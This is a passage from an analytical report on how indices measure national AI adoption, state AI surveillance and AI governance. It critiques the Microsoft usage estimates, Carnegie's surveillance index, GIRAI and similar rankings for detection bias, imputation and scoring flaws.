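The method is weakest in countries where most people go online only by phone. Microsoft has to infer their behaviour from that of computer owners in the same country, who tend to be richer and better educated, and this probably raises the estimate. But counting visits to AI websites misses the use of assistants inside messaging apps, which lowers it. Nobody can tell from Microsoft's data which error is larger.

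Leaving out one of China's most popular chatbots causes a clearer bias. Our World in Data's list of 19 tools includes DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen but not ByteDance's Doubao, so someone who uses only Doubao counts as a non-user. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft also has limited data from Russia, Iran and parts of China.

AI companies have better usage records, but each company's records cover only its own users. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Israel ranked first, with about seven times the use expected from its working-age population, and Singapore had about 4.6 times. A country could rank low on this measure simply because its people prefer ChatGPT. OpenAI's research, published the same month, showed that ChatGPT use was growing especially fast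 in low- and middle-income countries, and a ranking based on Claude use might well not reflect that growth.

Neither company offers its chatbot in China, Russia or Iran. Some people there use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country. A company that locates users by network address will then count them in the wrong country. This inflates usage rates most in small countries with many VPN servers. In a country with four million people of working age, 100,000 misplaced users would add 2.5 percentage points to the measured share who use the chatbot.

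Web traffic is an alternative to one firm's records. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, uses data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb to compare countries. The data cover competing chatbots in the same way, but website visits leave out much of what people do in phone apps.

### What businesses report

Official surveys ask firms directly and draw their samples from business registers, but the results depend heavily on what is asked and which firms answer. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024. A worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Misra and colleagues, put the figure at 78% of organisations at about the same time. Large companies, which adopt AI sooner, make up a far larger share of McKinsey's sample than of firms in general. The US Census Bureau at first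 asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The reported rate jumped when it widened the question in late 2025 to cover any business function.

Business surveys can also reverse the order of countries in Microsoft's estimates. Denmark came first in the EU in Eurostat's surveys for both 2024 and 2025, but Microsoft put its rate at 26.6% in mid-2025, just behind Hungary, where far fewer firms report using AI. Danish firms may have taken up AI more readily than Danes in general. Alternatively, if few Danes share data with Microsoft, the mixing step could have lowered Denmark's rate.

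### Two countries, several answers

The United Arab Emirates does well on every measure of use, but the measures differ. Ata reports that the World Bank ranks the country in the top ten for ChatGPT use relative to internet users. *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers* (Abigael, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 residents.

| Source | Whom the figure covers | What counts as use | Result for the Emirates |
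|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | One visit to any of the tracked tools | 73.3%, first in the world |
| World Bank, 2026 | Internet users | ChatGPT only | Top ten |
| Study reported by Abigael, 2026 | Workers | Use of AI, as workers report it | 85% |

The two percentages are compatible. If four-fifths of working-age residents have jobs, the 85% of workers who use AI make up 68% of the working-age population. About a quarter of the people without jobs would have to use AI to bring the total to 73%. Either figure could still be wrong, because a survey can easily miss construction workers in labour camps, and Microsoft can't observe the many who have only a phone.

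The choice of population can affect a usage figure more than the choice of source. Misra and colleagues estimate that 12% of Zambia's working-age population uses AI, compared with 34% of its people with internet access. Across the 15 countries in their study with the least internet access, the average rate among connected people was 23%, compared with 20% elsewhere. The same data can therefore support claims that poor countries are far behind and that their internet users are slightly ahead.

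Sources conflict on how many Americans use AI. Microsoft (2026) estimates American use at 28.3% in the second half of 2025, the figure used in Stanford's AI Index. In August 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64, and about 55% said they used generative AI. Some people may exaggerate in surveys, but probably not enough to double the rate. Microsoft has to assume that Mac owners use AI as much as Windows users do, which matters more in the United States because Macs are unusually common there.

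The survey is the better guide to how many Americans use AI, because it covered use on all their devices. It can't establish the country's rank, since Microsoft may have underestimated other countries too. But small errors in the estimates can change a rank considerably. In the mid-2025 estimates, only 1.5 percentage points separated Denmark in 19th place from Costa Rica in 30th, and ten more points would have lifted the United States from 23rd into the top ten. The evidence that America lags in deployment is therefore weaker than the country's exact rank suggests.

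### Filling the gaps

Where a country has no figure for an indicator, Fattorini and colleagues use the median of all countries for that year. How much credit this gives the country depends on how the values are distributed. Most countries attract a tiny fraction of the AI investment that the United States does, so the median after min-max normalisation is close to zero, and a country with no figure gets almost no credit. On an indicator where values are spread evenly, the same rule would give it about half the available points.

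Microsoft uses regional averages for countries with too little data or fewer than two million people. Misra and colleagues put Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda in one East African group. As Our World in Data notes, several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. The averages hide any difference in AI use between Ethiopia and Burundi, and a government that doubled AI use in its country would see little change in its figure.

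GIRAI handled missing data more carefully and documented the consequences. The 2026 edition takes 15 indicators from other organisations, on matters such as the rule of law and the cost of phones. Coverage averages 96.4%, but the gaps are concentrated in a few places. Palestine lacks eight of the 15 indicators, Kosovo seven, and Hong Kong and Antigua and Barbuda five each. To fill a gap, Adeleke and colleagues first looked for an older figure from the same source. If there was none, they generally used the average for countries in the same region and income group, and widened the region if there were too few.

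To check the index, auditors replaced the missing values with zeros. Most countries' ranks hardly changed, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each shifted by ten or more places, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine by at least four. The auditors could not rule out that the first two countries' ranks reflected the method of filling gaps more than conditions there.

Few people would defend zero as a best guess, so the test probably exaggerates the uncertainty for most countries. Adeleke and colleagues also point out that leaving a gap empty is no more neutral, because the country's other indicators then count for more. But the average of peaceful neighbours is a poor guide to institutions in Palestine during and after a war. These indicators make up 30% of a country's score before penalties, so estimates account for roughly a sixth of Palestine's score. For such a country, GIRAI could publish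 scores only for the indicators that have data and leave the country out of the ranking.

Data gaps are most common in small, poor or secretive countries and in those at war. A map of data centres in Stanford HAI's 2026 report marks many African countries as having no available data, which is more honest than reporting zero. A composite index needs a number for every country on every indicator, and readers of the final score can't tell which numbers were measured and which were filled in.

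### How quickly the figures go out of date

Fattorini and colleagues published their ranking in November 2024 with data for 2023. The current edition stops at the end of 2024, so in December 2026 its latest data are almost two years old.

In that time, American private investment in AI went from about 12 times China's in 2024 to 23 times in 2025. Over the same year, the best score on OSWorld, a test of whether AI systems can carry out tasks on a computer, rose from about 5% to 66.3%, according to Stanford HAI. The older investment figures still rank the United States first, but they badly understate its lead, and an official could easily mistake the old ratio for the current one.

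Usage records are much quicker. Microsoft published its figures for the second quarter of 2026 less than three months after the quarter ended, and Misra and colleagues could see AI use jump after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. Patent counts are among the slowest measures, because an office may take years to grant a patent. An index that combines the two puts this year's behaviour and inventions from several years ago under a single date. Index makers could print the period each indicator covers beside its value. They could also update investment, models and usage every quarter, and leave slower measures such as patents to the annual edition.

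## Counting state surveillance and other harmful uses from public evidence

State surveillance with AI is harder to count than investment or adoption. Companies that raise money or gain users usually want people to know, which leaves records to count, but a government that uses AI to watch its critics has good reason to keep quiet. Researchers who count these systems from outside must rely on newspapers, company brochures, contracts and lawsuits, which are much easier to find in some countries than in others.

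### The Carnegie index

The Carnegie Endowment's AI Global Surveillance Index used this kind of search to cover 176 countries with very little money. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) describes how one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news articles, company documents, academic papers and reports by campaign groups, mostly from 2017 to 2019, in English and other languages. They looked for facial recognition, "smart policing" software that identifies suspects or predicts crime, and "safe city" platforms, which link a city's cameras and sensors to a control room. Feldstein trusted large international newspapers most, then national media, and accepted blogs and other web pages only when several sources agreed.

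Each country received a yes or a no, depending on whether public sources documented AI surveillance there. Seventy-five countries, or 43%, received a yes. The sources documented facial recognition in 64 of them, safe city platforms in 56 and smart policing in 52.

Feldstein sorted the countries by type of government and found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies, with 41% for both of the groups in between. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the grouping averages scores from the older indices by Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem on a ten-point scale. A country counts as a liberal democracy from 8 points and as a closed autocracy below 2.5.

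A country gets a yes for any use of AI surveillance, lawful or unlawful, at any scale, so these percentages do not mean that democracies spy on their citizens more. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system of cameras with a command centre. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities combine biometric surveillance with social media monitoring to control a whole region. Either would be enough for a yes. Feldstein considered scoring how heavily each government uses AI surveillance but decided against it, because there was so little information that the scores would mostly reflect the researchers' own leanings. He also writes that autocratic governments are more prone to abuse the technology.

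A yes-or-no code is also more likely to give large countries a yes. Suppose every city has a 5% chance of buying a system that ends up in the press. A country with one city then has a 5% chance of a yes, and a country with twenty has a 64% chance. This may partly explain why 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders are on the list, which Feldstein presents as a strong relationship between military spending and AI surveillance.

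Feldstein acknowledges the limits of his sources. Huawei has an incentive to advertise its surveillance projects, while other companies keep theirs out of public view. Governments hide their capabilities, and it is sometimes unclear whether a system uses AI. He left out eight countries where the evidence was only circumstantial: Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. None was a liberal democracy by Carnegie's cut-off, so adding them would narrow the gap between liberal democracies and the rest.

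The latest edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), raised the total to 97 of 179 countries. That is 22 more than three years earlier, but the definition also changed, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The update added social media surveillance, which it found in 38 countries, and systems that use "big data" without necessarily using AI. It left out automated border control at airports and surveillance by private businesses. The count for facial recognition rose from 64 to 78 countries even though its definition had narrowed, so it is better evidence of real growth than the total.

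Democracies were again slightly more likely than autocracies to be included. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein reports that 52 of the 97 countries were democracies, this time using only V-Dem's classification. V-Dem counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies for 2021, so the 97 countries included 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies.

### Ordinary cameras and vendor publicity

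*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, is the most detailed criticism of the first edition. It lists sources that had nothing to do with AI. Two were 2009 case studies of simple network cameras that the Swedish company Axis had supplied in China and South Korea. Another described an ordinary camera system on the Los Angeles metro. For Canada, the bibliography included sources about shopping malls that were testing facial recognition and a city that used sensors to find leaks in its water pipes.

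Feldstein accepted much of this and removed the Axis material and the malls. He replied that the water sensors had never counted toward Canada's result because he had filed them under "smart city" as background, and he changed the label to make that clear. Such mistakes may not change a yes-or-no code for a country with a dozen good sources, but one bad source is enough to put a country on the list if it is the only one.

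IPVM also argued that the count was far too low. The Chinese manufacturer Hikvision sells cameras with AI in almost every country, and anyone in the United States could buy the same facial recognition model online that it supplied to Xinjiang. Feldstein answered that he wanted to document government use at scale, and that a few cameras in one police department mean much less than a thousand connected to a security centre. That distinction is sensible, but his index does not reflect it, because a country can get a yes for use of any size.

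IPVM's objections to the lists of "key companies" were harder to answer. Axis was listed as a key supplier in China, where it sells very little, but Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition firm that does 95% of its business there, was not. SenseTime, then the most valuable AI start-up in the world, was listed as a key company only in Mongolia. The ranking of suppliers by number of countries put Huawei far ahead and IBM among the leaders. IPVM attributed this mostly to the case studies both firms publish about their city projects. IBM had closed its video analytics programme earlier that year. Feldstein replied that he did not want to drop the companies altogether but wanted to be accurate about who supplied what. IPVM sympathised and admitted that it would itself struggle to name the key suppliers in more than 70 countries.

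Vendor publicity also affects the country results. Feldstein was struck by how many of the safe city case studies on Huawei's website came from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Satisfied customers in rich democracies are good advertising, so their projects are probably more likely than average to leave public evidence.

### How unequal detection can reverse a ranking

The detection rate is the share of real cases that leave public evidence an index can find. If researchers never list a country by mistake, then for any group of countries:

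observed share = true share × detection rate

The invented figures below reproduce Carnegie's percentages for 2019.

| Group | True share with AI surveillance | Detection rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| Closed autocracies | 90% | 41% | 37% |

In this example, AI surveillance is 1.5 times as common in autocracies as in democracies, yet democracies rank first in the published figures. A smaller gap in detection could have the same effect. The true order is the reverse of the published one whenever the detection rate in autocracies is less than 37/51, or about 73%, of the rate in democracies. If Feldstein's team found 80% of the cases in democracies, finding fewer than 58% of those in autocracies would be enough to reverse the order.

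A gap of this kind is likely because in most democracies reporters can request official documents, councils publish their budgets and campaigners can sue the police, while a journalist who asks the same questions in Turkmenistan may go to prison. Feldstein's rules on sources widen the gap. They prevent errors, but partly by lowering the detection rate where the press is weakest, since it is hard to confirm a blog post from a country without independent national media. The first edition found AI surveillance in less than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and it may have missed some there too. Feldstein attributes the low figure to the region's slow technological development, which is probably right in part, but international newspapers also report less on African cities than on European ones.

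But not every autocracy is hard to observe. Some want visitors and dissidents to know about their surveillance cameras, and foreign suppliers announce sales to Gulf monarchies in press releases. The detection rate may therefore differ as much between two autocracies as between autocracies and democracies in general, and no single correction would fix the figures.

False positives complicate the formula. If the false-positive rate is the share of countries without AI surveillance that an index lists anyway, then:

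observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose 40% of the countries in both groups use AI surveillance and researchers detect 80% of these cases, so they correctly identify it in 32% of each group. Suppose they also mistake ordinary cameras for AI in 32% of the democracies without AI surveillance, where vendors publish many case studies, and in 8% of the autocracies without it. The observed shares again come to 51% and 37%, even though actual use is the same in both groups. An error rate of 32% is implausibly high, especially after Feldstein's corrections, but a much lower rate could still explain part of the gap, and unequal detection could explain the rest.

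If false positives are rare, the index's figures are still valid as minimums, so at least 37% of closed autocracies had AI surveillance in 2019, and Feldstein rightly writes "at least seventy-five" countries. Comparing groups of countries requires an estimate of each group's detection rate, which the index doesn't have.

Two teams can produce such an estimate by searching separately. If the second team finds 50 countries and 40 of them are also on the first team's list, the first team's detection rate is about 80%. Statisticians use a version of this method to estimate deaths in civil wars from overlapping lists of victims. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but two teams that read the same newspapers will miss the same secret systems. The estimated detection rate would then be too high, most of all in closed states.

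### When monitors look harder

Detection rates also change over time, and human rights researchers have argued about the consequences for more than a decade. They usually use scores that coders assign after reading the yearly country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Those scores showed hardly any improvement in how governments had treated their citizens since around 1980. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that stricter monitoring had hidden real progress. Monitors had more sources, looked in more places and classed more acts as abuse, so a government that behaved exactly as it had in 1980 would get a worse report.

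Fariss treated respect for human rights as a hidden quantity and estimated it from many measures at once. He let the standard behind each score shift from year to year for scores that came from the yearly reports. He kept the standard fixed for records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers compile afterwards from all the evidence available. The estimates then showed a clear improvement in respect for human rights.

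David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the upward trend came almost entirely from the data on mass killings. They replaced the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model still produced the same trend. When they made all the measures count in a similar way, the improvement disappeared. Fariss answered in 2019 that they had looked for the change in the wrong place, because academics might apply the same coding rules every year, but the organisations that write the reports had changed what they recorded. Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park later tested this directly in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* and found no drift among the coders but considerable change in the reports.

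That supports Fariss's premise that reporting has changed. It does not show how much human rights have improved, because the size of the correction depends on which records researchers assume are stable. Cingranelli and Filippov's random-number test is a serious objection to using mass killings, which are rare, as the yardstick for everyday torture.

Counts of AI surveillance are even more exposed to this problem. Carnegie's observed share rose from 43% in 2019 to 54% in 2022. If the true share had stayed at 60% throughout, a rise in the detection rate from 71% to 90% would have produced the same increase. Surveillance probably spread in those years, but press interest in it also grew, and Feldstein's team had three more years to search. In the first edition, Feldstein notes that Freedom House had found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries in the year to May 2018. He found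 it in 47 of the same 65 a year later and describes the number as having risen. It is unlikely that 29 governments bought such systems within a year, so much of the jump must come from a different search.

### Unacceptable-risk systems in 35 countries

GIRAI, the index of responsible AI, covers a wider range of harmful uses. Adeleke and colleagues asked a researcher in each of 135 countries for credible evidence that the national government had deployed AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The categories include mass biometric surveillance, misuse in policing and criminal justice, social scoring, influence operations, AI in armed conflict and public services that discriminate. The researchers used the EU's AI Act as a reference and covered November 2023 to September 2025.

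The researchers found evidence in 35 countries, and more than half of it concerned mass biometric surveillance. As Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, a country could have at most one case in each of seven categories. No country had more than four. The one-case limit hides scale, as Carnegie's yes-or-no measure does, because a nationwide camera network counts the same as a system in one city. The researchers also recorded only whether a system fell into a category, not how much damage it had done.

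Fourteen of the 30 countries with the best overall GIRAI scores are on its list of 35, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Japan, but only four of the bottom 30 are (Uganda, Bolivia, Belarus and Myanmar). Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Azerbaijan have no recorded case. Poorer states may own fewer AI systems, which would explain why South Sudan or Chad is missing from the list, but not why Azerbaijan is.

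Adeleke and colleagues themselves warn that abuses may go unreported where civil society is weak or information is hard to get, and that more transparent countries may be "victims of detection bias". Two of the three governments they single out for disclosing their own algorithms, Canada's and the Netherlands', are on the list of 35. Because GIRAI deducts points for these cases, a government that hides its systems well keeps a better score than one that publishes them.

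Adeleke and colleagues take the variety of countries on the list, which also includes China, Saudi Arabia and Belarus, as a sign that collecting such evidence is feasible. The list does show that researchers can find cases in some closed states, but not that they find them as often as in open ones. Local researchers know the language and the institutions, which should help, but they run a greater personal risk than foreign analysts when they document what their own government does.

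GIRAI also leaves out countries where the project could not recruit a suitable researcher, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Feldstein named Russia in 2019 as one of the governments that exploit AI for mass surveillance. The figure of 35 out of 135 (26%) is therefore not a worldwide rate, because it omits several states where one would most expect to find a case.

GIRAI could use scores it already collects to decide how to record a country where researchers find no harmful uses. It scores access to public information in 116 of its 135 countries and civil society's ability to hold governments to account in 132. Finding no cases is some evidence that there are none if these scores are high, but if they are very low, "unknown" would be a more accurate entry than zero.

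### Stricter definitions and wider searches

A stricter definition is one answer to IPVM's complaint about ordinary cameras. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, counted only policing and public security "platforms" from Chinese suppliers. A platform gathers data from sources such as cameras, criminal records and licence plate readers, analyses them together and feeds at least one command centre, so a city that has only bought Hikvision cameras is not counted.

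Greitens used a stricter definition but still found platforms in at least 80 countries. Her dataset goes back to 2008, and her team searched in Chinese, French and Spanish as well as English. She compares her results with earlier counts by Freedom House, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and with Huawei's annual report.

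| Source of the count | Year | Countries with Chinese surveillance technology |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 2018 | 18 |
| ASPI | 2019 | 43 |
| CSIS | 2019 | 52 |
| Feldstein | 2019 | 63 |
| Greitens | 2020 | At least 80 |
| Huawei, its own projects only | 2018 | More than 100 countries and regions |

The counts use different definitions, but differences in how they searched probably matter more, because one of the strictest definitions produced the highest of the five counts by outsiders. Greitens thinks the true number lies between the think tanks' figures and Huawei's, since the company has an incentive to exaggerate. If she is right, the think tanks missed many countries even though the main supplier was eager to advertise. They must detect an even smaller share of the countries served by suppliers that avoid publicity.

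Greitens also found that a country's level of democracy had little to do with whether it adopted a Chinese platform. High crime rates and strategic importance to China made adoption more likely.

### Trade deals and contracts

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by counting sales. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started from the 1,300 items in Feldstein's bibliography and confirmed that 313 described an international AI deal. (The others may still be accurate, since a source can document surveillance without mentioning a sale.) They then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's report and of 2,878 surveillance firms from a financial database. They ended up with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136 countries, compared with the 75 countries covered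 by Feldstein's bibliography.

Part of the increase comes from Beraja and colleagues' wider definition, which includes private buyers. They argue that many private firms buy on behalf of governments, but a bank that installs facial recognition at its own doors would also count.

They also checked their software for mistakes by reading all 206 sources it had rejected for one test company, Google. Only two described a real deal, so the software misses few deals that appear in a source. The test can't detect deals that never reached a website or a newspaper.

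Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies again lead on a simple count, averaging 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But mature democracies are richer and import more advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, adjusting for the distance between the trading countries and the size of their economies. An autocracy or weak democracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy those other products from any given exporting country, but only about half a percentage point less likely to buy surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies thus buy more surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced products would suggest.

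Hidden deals probably strengthen this result. The figures for other products come from official trade statistics, while those for AI come from public announcements, so the estimate is too low if autocracies keep some of their AI purchases secret. American companies might also keep quiet about sales to autocracies, which would make China look unusually willing to supply them. Beraja and colleagues repeated the comparison between China and other exporters excluding American sales and got very similar results.

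Because deals have dates, researchers can use them to study when governments buy surveillance AI, which they could not do with a list of countries with and without AI surveillance. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest, and mature democracies showed no such pattern.

Trade data are nevertheless a poor guide to how much surveillance a country has. They leave out whatever a government buys at home, so China, which has the largest surveillance industry, would look like a modest user. The value of most deals is also unknown. Beraja and colleagues have values for only about 5% of them, with a median of roughly $22 million for both Chinese and other exporters.

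Procurement records can fill some of these gaps, since a contract normally lists the agency, date, price and equipment. Such records also exist outside democracies. Beraja and colleagues used contracts from China's procurement database and found that police departments bought AI partly to suppress unrest. Police purchases in a Chinese city can therefore be easier to study than those in a democracy that exempts its police from disclosure.

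Such exemptions are common. Feldstein cites Eduardo Ferreyra, of the Argentine civil rights group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, who says governments avoid publishing contracts for new surveillance technology. Official registers of the algorithms governments use would help, but the OECD counts open ones in only 6 of 36 member countries. Governments need no tender to accept gifts, such as Huawei's system in Valenciennes, or free trials. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that American police officers had used trial accounts for the facial recognition service Clearview AI, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge.

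A contract also proves only that somebody agreed to buy a system. According to Feldstein, a smart city project in Kenya had barely begun after thirteen years. In Lahore, Pakistan, the authorities installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next few years. People he interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater", meant to intimidate and of little use against crime. A deployment index could record separately whether a government has announced a system, paid for it, installed it and used it, with a source for each. The entry for use would be blank for most countries, because outsiders can see a camera much more easily than they can find out whether anyone runs facial recognition on its images.

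## Scoring laws, policies and safety readiness

Governments publish their AI laws and strategies even when they hide their surveillance systems, so index makers have far more evidence about rules than about how officials apply them. But a published law may have no effect. Corruption researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s, and some began to score rules separately from how they were applied.

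### Laws that exist and laws that work

Global Integrity, a non-profit in Washington, recruited local researchers and journalists to score safeguards against corruption. Its *Liberia Local Governance Toolkit* describes the method it used in Liberia's 15 counties in 2007 and 2008. An "in law" indicator gave a county 100 points if a rule or institution existed and zero if it didn't. An "in practice" indicator rated how well something worked, from 0 to 100 in steps of 25. One of these rated how quickly the courts resolved appeals. A county got 100 if cases moved steadily despite some backlog, 50 if simple cases sometimes took years, and zero if they might never end.

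Global Integrity then averaged the in-law and in-practice indicators into one county score, which hid the difference between them. A county that scores 100 in law and 25 in practice gets the same 62.5 as one that scores 50 in law and 75 in practice, though officials in the second county do far more to control corruption.

Scores for laws and for their enforcement are more useful side by side. In its 2009 report on 35 countries, Global Integrity subtracted one from the other to get an "implementation gap" for each country's anti-corruption laws. The gap was widest in Uganda and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. A score based on laws alone would have made Bosnia look much better than it was. Global Integrity found that Bosnia had become skilled at passing laws to satisfy foreign donors, but its national ombudsman rarely acted on complaints and the election agency's auditors struggled to check campaign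 donations.

Global Integrity stopped ranking countries after that edition. Its managing director, Nathaniel Heller, said a single number was too blunt to inform policy choices. In July 2018 Global Integrity dropped the legal questions from its yearly survey of all 54 African countries to focus on what happens in practice. U4's *Measurement and assessment repository*, from an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, lists 54 in-practice indicators for the survey. Dropping the legal questions makes sense once most countries have the laws, because an indicator on which every country scores 100 no longer distinguishes between them. AI law has not reached that stage, so an AI index still needs indicators of both law and practice.

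The OECD scores anti-corruption regulations and their implementation separately. Its members meet 63% of its standards for regulations on average but only 44% of those for implementation, a gap of 19 points, according to *Countries continue investing in their anti-corruption and integrity frameworks* (2026). The gap is 26 points in partner countries. For example, most countries have conflict-of-interest rules for judges and prosecutors, but these officials consistently file the required declarations in less than a third of OECD members. The size of the gap depends partly on how demanding each checklist is, so 19 points has no meaning by itself. Comparing the gap between countries, or in one country over time, is sound as long as the checklists stay the same.

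### Separating conditions from outcomes

Even a rule that officials follow may not produce the intended result. The Positive Peace Index allows for this by scoring conditions such as low corruption and good relations with neighbours separately from the violence that the Global Peace Index measures.

To choose the conditions it links to peace, the Institute for Economics & Peace analysed more than 24,700 data series and surveys and kept the 24 indicators with the strongest statistical relationship to the Global Peace Index (*Positive Peace Report 2024*, 2024). This more or less guarantees that the resulting index agrees with the Global Peace Index, so their agreement is poor evidence that the conditions cause peace. War also ruins courts and businesses, so some of the causation must run the other way. The institute's *Positive Peace Report 2026* (2026) calls peace a foundation of a functioning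 society rather than a by-product of one.

Prediction is a better test. In the 2024 report, the Institute for Economics & Peace says that 90% of the countries its model predicted would become much less peaceful did so. Judging that figure also requires knowing how many declines the model missed. If a model flags ten countries and nine of them decline, its record is 90% even if thirty countries it didn't flag decline just as much.

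Makers of AI indices can also separate conditions from outcomes, but they can't yet choose indicators by checking which laws and institutions correlate with harm from AI. Nobody has an equivalent of the Global Peace Index that measures that harm.

### How GIRAI scores a policy

GIRAI has the most detailed published rules for scoring AI policies. Adeleke and colleagues assess 17 policy topics, including human oversight and impact assessments, and a country can earn up to 22 points on each. Up to 16 of these are for "frameworks", meaning laws, policies, strategies and guidelines. The other six are for "initiatives", meaning programmes, projects or institutions that carry out a framework or address the topic without one.

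| Part of the score | Maximum | How a country earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 12 for a binding law, 7 for a guideline, 1 for a draft |
| Scope | 1 | The document applies across sectors |
| Consultation | 1 | The government consulted stakeholders |
| Operation | 1 | The document provides for things like an implementing body and monitoring |
| Coverage | 1 | The document deals with the three or four themes listed for the topic |
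| Initiatives | 6 | 2 points each, for up to three per framework |

The points for initiatives are added to those for frameworks and converted to a scale of 100:

policy score = (framework points + initiative points) ÷ 22 × 100

Suppose Country A passes a binding AI safety law after a public consultation. The law applies to companies and the state in every sector and covers every listed theme, but it does not provide for an implementing body or monitoring, and the government does nothing else. Country B has only a guideline, with the same scope and coverage, but runs three programmes to make AI systems safer.

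| | Country A: law, no activity | Country B: guideline, three programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 7 |
| Scope and coverage | 2 | 2 |
| Consultation | 1 | Not scored for guidelines |
| Operation | 0 | Not scored for guidelines |
| Initiatives | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Policy score | 68.2 | 68.2 |

The tie is defensible, because a law may change what companies do before anyone inspects them, and B's next government could close the programmes. But the two countries need opposite advice, and the score can't show which country needs which. If A's parliament amended the law to name an implementing body and require monitoring, A would earn one more point and overtake B with a score of 72.7, even if that body never hired any staff.

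The rules can also penalize a country for publishing a second document. Adeleke and colleagues average the two framework scores because they assume the documents complement each other. If Country A added Country B's guideline to its law, its framework score would fall from 15 to 12. Using the higher score would remove this penalty. The opposite problem arises when a law covers only the state or only private actors. Such a law gets half its points on its own, but adding a second document of any kind removes the halving.

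The index scores initiatives by number, so a permanent inspectorate and a short training course earn two points each. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not directly assess the effectiveness" of policies or the effects of AI on people's rights. They chose this design partly because researchers in 135 countries need public evidence that others can verify. The first edition recorded little about frameworks beyond their existence and legal force, so the second added points for provisions such as monitoring and counted up to three initiatives instead of one. Adeleke and colleagues include drafts because a policy can influence people before a government adopts it. They give government policy 60% of a country's score before penalties because they assume it is the main driver of responsible AI.

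These are good reasons to collect evidence about documents, but they don't justify giving the type of document up to twelve times as many points as the provisions for implementing it. For laws, the researchers don't even record whether there is a budget for enforcement.

How an index scores the EU's AI Act can affect its ranking of countries. Adeleke and colleagues treat the Act as equivalent to a national law, and 15 of the top 20 countries in GIRAI are EU members. Data collection ended in September 2025, before the Act's main rules for high-risk systems applied. EU members also tend to do well on GIRAI's other indicators, such as the rule of law, so the Act probably explains only part of their lead.

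Financial Nigeria reports that GIRAI's researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and 45% in the Global South, where 78% of frameworks are non-binding. African Wireless Communications (2026) reports that the weakest area worldwide is governments' own use of AI in public services. A single initiative can count as evidence of implementation, so the share of policies that work well is probably even lower. These figures are more informative than the combined policy score, and GIRAI could publish them for each country beside its rank.

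### Strategies and implementation in other indices

Oxford Insights separates plans from actions more clearly. In its index, Iida and colleagues score a government's strategy and the resources behind it under Policy Capacity, its rules and principles under Governance, and its own use of AI under Public Sector Adoption. Readers can therefore identify countries that have an ambitious strategy but have done little to carry it out. Iida and colleagues also accept voluntary programmes as an alternative to legislation because political systems differ, so a voluntary code could score well in their index but lose points in GIRAI.

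Iida and colleagues define implementation broadly, however. Their first example of AI "moving from strategy to reality" is itself a strategy, Canada's plan for AI in its federal public service. Their second, Nigeria's AI Scaling Hub, is closer to implementation because it is an organisation with work to do. Both examples concern the spread of AI, and a government can carry out its plans for that quickly while neglecting safeguards. Iida and colleagues note that many countries still lack dedicated funding for AI, so actual spending on oversight would be a useful indicator.

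The AGILE Index has four pillars, covering AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The instruments pillar counts strategies, governance bodies and legislation separately, so a country gets credit for a plan and further credit for an institution to carry it out. The effectiveness pillar does not provide the measure of results that GIRAI lacks, because it covers things such as public understanding and acceptance of AI, the openness of data and algorithms, and research on AI governance. People may accept AI because it is well regulated or because they don't know about its failures. Because the index includes AI development, a strong AI industry also raises a country's governance score, regardless of what its regulators do.

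### Indices that claim to measure safety

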